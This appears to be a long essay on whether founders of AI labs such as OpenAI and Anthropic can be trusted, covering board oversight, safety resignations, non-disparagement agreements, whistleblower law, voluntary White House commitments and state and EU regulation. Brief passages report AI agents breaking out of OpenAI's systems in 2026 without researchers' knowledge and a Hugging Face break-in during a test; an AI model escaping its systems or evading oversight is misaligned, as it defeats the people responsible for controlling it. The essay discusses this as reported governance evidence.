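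*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment that campaigners published a year later, describes some terms of the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California. The foundation had to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board, and had to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. These are written commitments to public officials, so unlike Altman's 2023 remark about the board, they do not depend on whether he still believes in them.

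The committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI. It has the final say on whether the company releases a new model, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes the company's board meetings.

A veto over releases may be more useful than the power to fire a chief executive. Firing him was the directors' main power in 2023, and using it endangered the whole company. The committee can delay one model for a month without making 750 people choose sides. It can also use the veto simply because it lacks information, whereas a board needs strong evidence to justify a dismissal.

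On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is better equipped to judge whether a safety test supports the staff's claims about it than any of the 2023 directors except Sutskever. He wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

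His arrival did not give the foundation a board independent of the company. Nine of its 11 directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, are non-voting observers there. If removing Altman took a simple majority of the foundation's directors, they would need votes from at least four of the nine. Directors who sit on both boards are not necessarily timid and may know the business better, but they owe duties both to a company that needs to satisfy investors and to a charity that is supposed to restrain it.

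*OpenAI Report Card* also reports that Altman owns stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that he, Brockman and D'Angelo all hold shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. D'Angelo is the only director left from the group that dismissed Altman. In 2023 Altman thought the board could supervise him partly because he owned no OpenAI shares, but he could still profit from OpenAI's decisions through his stakes in companies that do business with it.

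Critics doubt that a few part-time directors can keep up with a lab of OpenAI's size, and the directors may be losing help from inside the lab. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Would a board have better evidence today?

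The board would now know more about releases. In 2023 Murati had to find out for herself that Kwon had not excused GPT-4 Turbo from review. If an executive falsely claimed such an exemption today, the committee should notice, because a model is not supposed to be released without its approval. OpenAI also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline in 2024, so someone in Murati's position could reach the board without passing screenshots through a colleague.

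The directors would have less of an advantage in spotting dangers that the staff had missed. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the agents broke out of OpenAI's systems in 2026 without its researchers' knowledge. By September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, so outsiders could not tell what the committee had learned or whether that had changed any of its decisions.

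Evidence about a chief executive's candour has improved least. If Altman misrepresented one director's views to another, the directors would still have to compare notes to find out. The investigation that should have settled the old allegations apparently left no report for new directors such as Christiano to read. They can read the transcripts from Musk's lawsuit, but those exist only because Musk, a rival, sued.

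Altman's supporters would also have far more to lose than in 2023. OpenAI was worth at most $90 billion in the share sale planned that year, and by September 2026 it was discussing a valuation above $1.2 trillion. A board that lost trust in him could improve its chances by suspending him on full pay while an outside firm interviewed witnesses and wrote a public report. It would first need to agree on a temporary replacement who wanted the job.

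## Employees who join, leave and warn

OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023, although the directors had told them almost nothing about why they dismissed him. On most safety questions, however, employees know more than directors or investors do, because they run the tests and see how much time a launch date leaves for testing. In July 2024 an unnamed OpenAI employee told *The Washington Post* that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, something published test scores could not have revealed. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, a remark repeated in techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*.

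Employees also have reasons to think well of their company. Part of their pay usually comes in shares, which could lose value if the public heard about a serious safety problem. Reporting a problem may mean accusing a friend. Many joined because they already believed in the company's purpose or its leaders.

### Why safety-minded people choose a lab

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, said that staff there understood the dangers but raced anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). People who believe this will find it easier to excuse their own lab's shortcuts, because even a hasty release can look safer than letting a rival win.

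Other employees have given reasons that have less to do with founders. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most work as well as people), wrote that its nonprofit status helped attract him. He worried when OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019, but was reassured that many colleagues did too. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 during a dispute over military uses of AI. Fortune (2026) reported that she called her decision "about principle, not people" and said she deeply respected Altman. She could trust him and still object to the company's decision.

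Trust in colleagues can matter as much as trust in the chief executive. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the company dissolved his team. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, left soon afterwards and gave both events as reasons, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Labs therefore face key-person risk well below the chief executive, and outsiders may never have heard of the person whose departure leads others to leave.

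### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over the four years. Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test large models, so the promise would help them a great deal if the company kept it.

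Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its priorities "for quite some time", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (Axios, 2024) also quotes his statement that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do.

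*The New Yorker* later reported that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to Tech Brew. That figure may not be comparable with the 20% the company had promised, which was a share of its mid-2023 capacity spread over four years. An even split would have given the team 5% of that capacity each year, or 2.5% of the new total if OpenAI's capacity then doubled. A team with 2% could therefore have been nearly on schedule, or far behind if its leaders expected most of the computing power early.

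Leike's complaint suggests that the team had less computing power than it needed, whatever the exact percentage. Outsiders could not work out the percentage because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had promised or how much the team used. An auditor could have found out from the company's usage records. Anyone who assumed in 2023 that OpenAI would keep the promise because Sutskever was in charge was therefore relying on trust in him instead of a fairly easy check. When he and Leike left, OpenAI lost the two people with the most reason to insist that it keep the promise.

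More safety researchers followed, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's co-founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16, as Fortune (2024) reported. Headcount is a rough measure, since OpenAI could have moved some of the work to other teams, and this estimate came from a critic. But if it was about right, the company had lost nearly half of the people best able to tell whether it was keeping its safety promises.

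### Coxon, Hubinger and Anthropic

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote when he resigned. He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilization. His post received more than 115 million views within days.

He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Giving up that equity makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was afraid that it would, because companies in a race "have to cut corners".

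Fortune (2026) criticized Coxon for offering no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning. The criticism is fair if his post is meant to prove misconduct. But Coxon was mainly describing what people at the labs believe, which his colleagues could confirm without leaking anything.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger considered the risk from current models low and worried about AI that improves itself, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher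 quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

Hubinger's percentage depends less on inside knowledge than people might assume. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity's loss of control over AI would end in extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it covers only ten years, but most of the survey's respondents worked outside Anthropic. Outsiders learn more from his statement about the missing plan, because he is in charge of much of the work that would have to produce one. He also said this publicly while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, when he and the company both had reasons to sound confident.

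*Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators as a response to the alarm over Coxon's warnings. Coxon's resignation may have done more to prompt that promise than to prove anything about Anthropic's conduct.

### Robinson and OpenAI

David Robinson's resignation is better evidence about one company, OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Those reports provide much of the information outsiders can use to judge an OpenAI model.

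In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". The company releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) took the passages containing this argument from TechCrunch. Robinson wanted the kind of care that nuclear plants require. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

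Robinson wrote that his colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). But he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". If he is right, OpenAI's safety process could be untrustworthy even if everyone outsiders meet there deserves their trust.

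OpenAI could reply that trial and error also made flying safe, as Altman has suggested. The comparison works as long as each failure is small enough to learn from. Robinson objects that nobody can promise this about the next model, and the Hugging Face break-in had already surprised the staff running the test.

### How much a resignation proves

People publicly quit AI labs for many reasons. Tech Brew (2026) reported at least four prominent public exits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in a single week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic, wrote about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Neither departure is much evidence that a lab tests its models badly.

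Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a serious safety deficiency. Suppose also that a public resignation over safety is 60% likely at a deficient lab and 30% likely at a sound one. Among 100 such labs, 20 would be deficient, and 12 of those would have a resignation. Of the 80 sound labs, 24 would have one. So 12 of the 36 labs with a resignation would be deficient, and the outsider's estimate should rise from 20% to 33% after a resignation.

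Suppose that gag terms, which forbid former staff to criticize the company, cut the share of deficient labs with a resignation from 60% to 35%. Seven deficient labs would have a resignation, compared with the same 24 sound labs, and the estimated chance that a lab with a resignation is deficient would rise only to about 23%. Gag terms also make silence from former staff less reassuring.

| | Estimate after a public resignation | Estimate after none |
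|---|---|---|
| Staff can speak freely | 33% | 12.5% |
| Gag terms silence some of them | 23% | 19% |

This assumes that the terms mostly silence people with something damaging to say, while people who leave over concerns about AI in general still speak out. If the terms halved both percentages, resignations would be rarer, but each would be as strong a piece of evidence as before.

A second resignation would raise the 33% to 50% if it were independent of the first, but Campbell's departure shows why resignations often aren't independent. Documents could be much stronger evidence than another resignation. If a departing employee published records of a skipped test, and such records were 20 times as likely to appear at a deficient lab as at a sound one, they would raise the original 20% to 83%.

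By this reasoning, Coxon's resignation should hardly change anyone's estimate of Anthropic's current practices, because his complaint about the race applies to careful labs as much as careless ones. Robinson's resignation should count more against OpenAI, because he described a fault in the company's own method and had watched it through 12 launches. Outsiders would still learn more from the test records for those launches.

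### What OpenAI's exit agreements hid

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

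Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. *Vox* then published company documents that contained the terms and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Even so, outsiders could compare his account with written evidence, which they can rarely do when a chief executive describes what he knew. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

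The agreements had already made silence hard to interpret. William Saunders, who worked on Superalignment, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. Outsiders could not tell whether he had nothing to say or was not free to speak. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the 13 withheld their names.

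The letter asked AI companies to stop using contracts to suppress criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It also asked them to tolerate open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information after other routes had failed. The last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because an employee can misjudge how serious the danger is and how sensitive the information is. But without that protection, the company decides whether anyone outside hears about a problem.

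### Whistleblower law in 2026

The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protected people who reported crimes, while many dangerous things an AI lab might do were legal. California narrowed this gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed.

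The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so a researcher like Coxon, who worked on training models, might not qualify. It applies to reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act, but not to reports to journalists or outside evaluators. The danger must also be specific, so vague fears about the race wouldn't count.

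Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic's filings misdescribed a safety test in a way that mattered to investors, an employee could report it under that law. OpenAI's employees mostly lack this protection while their company stays private. In the European Union, rules protecting people who report breaches of the AI Act began to apply in August 2026.

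### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, outside groups that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said the company told him by phone or in person, never in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR.

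Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove her access.

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an evaluator. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their open letter, including that it keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

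Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Labs need to protect secrets, and reading an executive's email could be a serious offence or a trivial one, depending on what Wang opened and why. But the researchers warned that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that can happen whichever account is true. If employees believe they could be fired for speaking frankly with METR, the best-informed will hold back the most. OpenAI could reduce that fear by giving each of the three a letter explaining why it fired them and leaving them free to publish it.

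### Whether to stay

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who trained many of the field's researchers, thinks safety-minded staff should leave the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argued that safety work inside the labs is not slowing a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He also described his own "motivated reasoning", saying he had played down colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to continue the work he loved.

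Bengio conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the answer, since he was inviting readers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. LawZero had just won more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. That doesn't make his argument wrong, and his account of motivated reasoning is persuasive because it counts against him.

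The main drawback of following Bengio's advice is that the labs would lose the employees most likely to report problems. Suppose four employees see a manager cut short a safety test, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 76%. If two of them leave and their replacements each have only a 10% chance of reporting it, that chance falls to 60%. Bengio could answer that reports achieve little if the race continues anyway, and that a lab which cannot hire good researchers will move more slowly.

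Staff can also threaten to leave without actually leaving, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of AI development, but they made no threat. Fortune (2026) counted at least five safety-motivated exits or group statements since 2023. A few hundred researchers who promised to resign unless their lab gave evaluators permanent access would probably have more influence than if they left one at a time.

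### Samin's case against Anthropic's leaders

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, argued in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025) that even the lab with the best reputation for safety had not earned its employees' trust. He reported that Amodei had privately assured people that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI laws while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. He also thought it had quietly loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules that tie its safeguards to how dangerous its models are.

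Some of these charges are much easier to check than others. Anyone can compare successive versions of the policy or read Anthropic's letters about SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. The company asked for major changes to the bill and later said that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Samin sees the changes as watering down a good bill, though they can also be defended as making a flawed one workable. The private assurances are harder to check because they depend on people's memories of conversations.

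Samin also criticized Anthropic for using secret non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish had written that Anthropic routinely put such terms in severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised a safety concern. The terms were milder than OpenAI's, but Anthropic too had started to remove them only after the scandal at OpenAI.

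People who reject Samin's conclusion argue that any honest leader would have revised early plans because AI has changed so much. That is a reasonable defence of Amodei's character, but it is less comforting for someone who took a job because of what he said, since circumstances will change again. Coxon's remark that he never saw Anthropic compromise safety is a stronger reply because he made it while criticizing the company. However, he had been there for only four months.

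Samin proposed better governance so that employees would not have to rely on the founders' good intentions. Anyone considering a job at Anthropic can now at least read the agreement behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust before accepting.

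## Governments between personal promises and legal duties

Governments can demand evidence that employees and investors can only ask for. A legislature can require safety tests, and a court can punish a company that hides the results. In the United States, however, federal officials have mostly asked lab heads for promises. Two states and the European Union have made rules that apply regardless of who runs a lab.

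### Testimony in the Senate

Altman testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively and brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and that a nonprofit governed the company.

Altman also asked for regulation. When Senator Lindsey Graham proposed an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI tools, Altman agreed. Senator John Kennedy, who had begun by suggesting that many members of Congress "do not understand artificial intelligence" (HYGO News, *3 Hypotheses From Kennedy*), then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman answered, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on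 artificial intelligence*, and he offered to recommend other people. Kennedy may not have meant the question as a serious job offer, but Altman's offer would have given a regulated company a say in choosing its regulator.

Senators could confirm from legal documents that a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and they could read what the company had published about GPT-4. But they had no access to the test records, and Altman named no standard that the audits had followed. Testifying under oath gave him a strong reason not to lie about the past, but much less reason to keep his assurances about future releases, because breaking a sincere promise is not perjury.

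A senator also learns very little from a general assurance of this kind. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab tests its models thoroughly. Suppose also that 95% of leaders at thorough labs would say under oath that their labs do, and that 90% of leaders at careless labs would say the same because they believe their own staff. The testimony then raises her estimate only to 51%.

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee that July. He warned that malign actors might use AI to make biological weapons more easily and recommended government-funded testing of the most powerful systems, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). The other witnesses in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023) were Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Neither worked for a frontier lab, so senators could ask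 them whether Amodei's warning was plausible, but not whether Anthropic's own safeguards worked.

Congress had still created no licensing agency when Altman returned to testify in May 2025. He and three other technology executives urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift for some of them. Altman wanted a single federal framework "that is light touch" (The Boston Globe, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). Fortune (2025) reported that the senators were largely friendly and deferential. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how far behind China was, Altman said the American lead was "not a huge amount of time".

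Altman may have changed his mind honestly, since Chinese models had improved a lot in two years. But a senator who had counted on his support for licensing had lost it. She was now relying on him to describe the competition that justified lighter rules, from which OpenAI stood to benefit.

In September 2024 the Senate also heard from witnesses with less reason to flatter the labs, including Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Saunders, who had left OpenAI's Superalignment team (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). Former insiders can tell senators which records to request, but they cannot produce them.

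### The promises of 2023 and how companies kept them

Four days before Amodei testified, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to test models internally and externally for dangers such as biological weapons, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and work on major social problems.

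Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July hearing, commended the administration for recognising the need to act, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). But the commitments included no penalties or monitoring. They also applied only to future models, and the July version covered only those more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals had arguably promised nothing about its next model.

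In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

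The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year later than the first group. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but the second figure cannot be right. No company met all three indicators, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because both had signed agreements with its AI safety institute.

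These scores measure how much evidence of compliance the companies published. A lab with excellent security could score zero if it kept the details secret, perhaps for good reason. A lab could also earn a point by describing a practice that its staff ignored, because the researchers did not check the companies' documents against other sources. OpenAI's score therefore shows that it was more open than most companies about its safety work, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the company did that work. OpenAI did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams.

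Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments and suggested that companies publish a report six months after signing, which would at least give outsiders something to test. Without such a report, a government checking whether Apple had kept its word in 2024 could learn little more than anyone could find online.

### The accord of September 2026

Three years later, President Trump also asked technology executives for promises. On 29 September 2026, he signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Brockman, Nvidia's Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella, went to the lunch, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), but neither company signed.

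The six companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The government announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

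The accord includes an outside auditor, which is an important improvement on the 2023 commitments. On the day of the signing, however, an outsider could check only that the six leaders had signed. The companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before.

The companies have since agreed on dates with a federal task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors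 have no deadline to finish their work.

Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has named an auditor, but they will find it harder to judge what the auditor's approval means. The companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, and each company sets its own minimum standards, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a lab had met a standard that was far too weak. If six auditors apply six different standards, the public won't be able to compare their reports.

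Supporters see the accord as a reasonable first step. Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, although he thought it left other questions open. The signatories acknowledge in the text that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and Zuckerberg called it a start. The case for it as a first step would be stronger if the signatories had set a date for reviewing the results. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

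### Duties that apply whoever is in charge

Three laws now impose safety duties on frontier labs, but none requires a full audit by an outsider. Testing by government institutes in the US and Britain comes closer, but depends on the labs' consent.

| Source of assurance | What it compels | What stays voluntary | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models and reports of serious incidents | Outside evaluation | In force since January 2026 |
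| New York's RAISE Act | Similar disclosures, with incident reports within 72 hours | Outside evaluation | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Signing the code of practice | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US and UK government institutes | Nothing | Access to models for testing | Active by agreement with labs |

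The main duties in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally. The act also protects some whistleblowers.

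California's SB 53 gives a company's own promises some legal force. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, whereas a lab that ignored its safety plan under the 2023 commitments risked embarrassment. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. It must disclose how far it used third-party evaluators, but the law doesn't require it to use any. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company worth a trillion dollars, so bad publicity is probably the larger deterrent.

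New York lawmakers passed a stricter bill in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. The law sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A permanent office could build expertise that a legislature loses after each election.

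The European Union can demand more. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to help. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

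Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which asks for independent outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All five must still obey the Act. The European Commission gets much of the resulting evidence in confidence, so the public must trust its officials instead of the founders. That is usually an improvement, because the officials have no shares in the lab and can demand more documents.

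The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute employ specialists who can test models themselves, often before release. Their findings can be better evidence than a company's own report. But a lab can limit what the testers see, or stop cooperating, without breaking a law. Current chief executives chose to allow this testing, and a successor could just as easily end it.

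Duties imposed by governments can also depend on individuals. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of very powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, although nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but the state laws face pressure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress has repeatedly considered overriding them.

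Private lawsuits add another duty that no founder can waive. Duball notes that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could demand internal records that OpenAI would not publish voluntarily.

### When officials distrust the messenger

Reputation can also hold back regulation. On the weekend of 12 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause in AI development. Critics soon questioned their motives, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, had repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the top labs could preserve their lead. Another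 investor, Gavin Baker, thought Amodei was surely sincere but said his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

The critics had a reasonable point about incentives, since a pause that stopped smaller competitors from catching up would benefit Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that former government evaluators also thought the two labs were trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

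A policy can benefit both Anthropic and the public. Asking whether Amodei is sincere does little to settle whether models are becoming dangerous or whether a pause would reduce the danger. Officials could address concerns about regulatory capture by, for example, having the government choose the evaluators and exempting smaller developers until their models reach a set level of capability.

The critics also had financial interests. Huang, who had played down fears of runaway AI, sells chips, and labs would buy fewer of them during a long slowdown. According to AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026), both he and Sacks advised the president. If financial interest disqualifies Amodei's advice, it should count against theirs too.

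Olson thought distrust of founders made swift oversight unlikely, even though people who doubt a founder's word have the most to gain from outside evidence. This was partly because the critics distrusted the evaluators too. METR had examined the Hugging Face incident, and sceptics pointed to its financial and personal ties with Anthropic. Evaluators in a small field will nearly always have worked with someone at a lab. Governments can reduce the problem by paying evaluators from public funds and requiring them to disclose their ties.

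Trump chose self-regulation for American companies and, before signing the September accord, said that the US "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026). At the time, some of his own advisers said the companies' leaders could not be trusted to propose rules.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Relations between officials and a founder can also affect how the state treats a company. In early 2026 the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its Claude models. Amodei refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

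The argument became personal. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God complex". In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it had not given Trump "dictator-style praise". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case.

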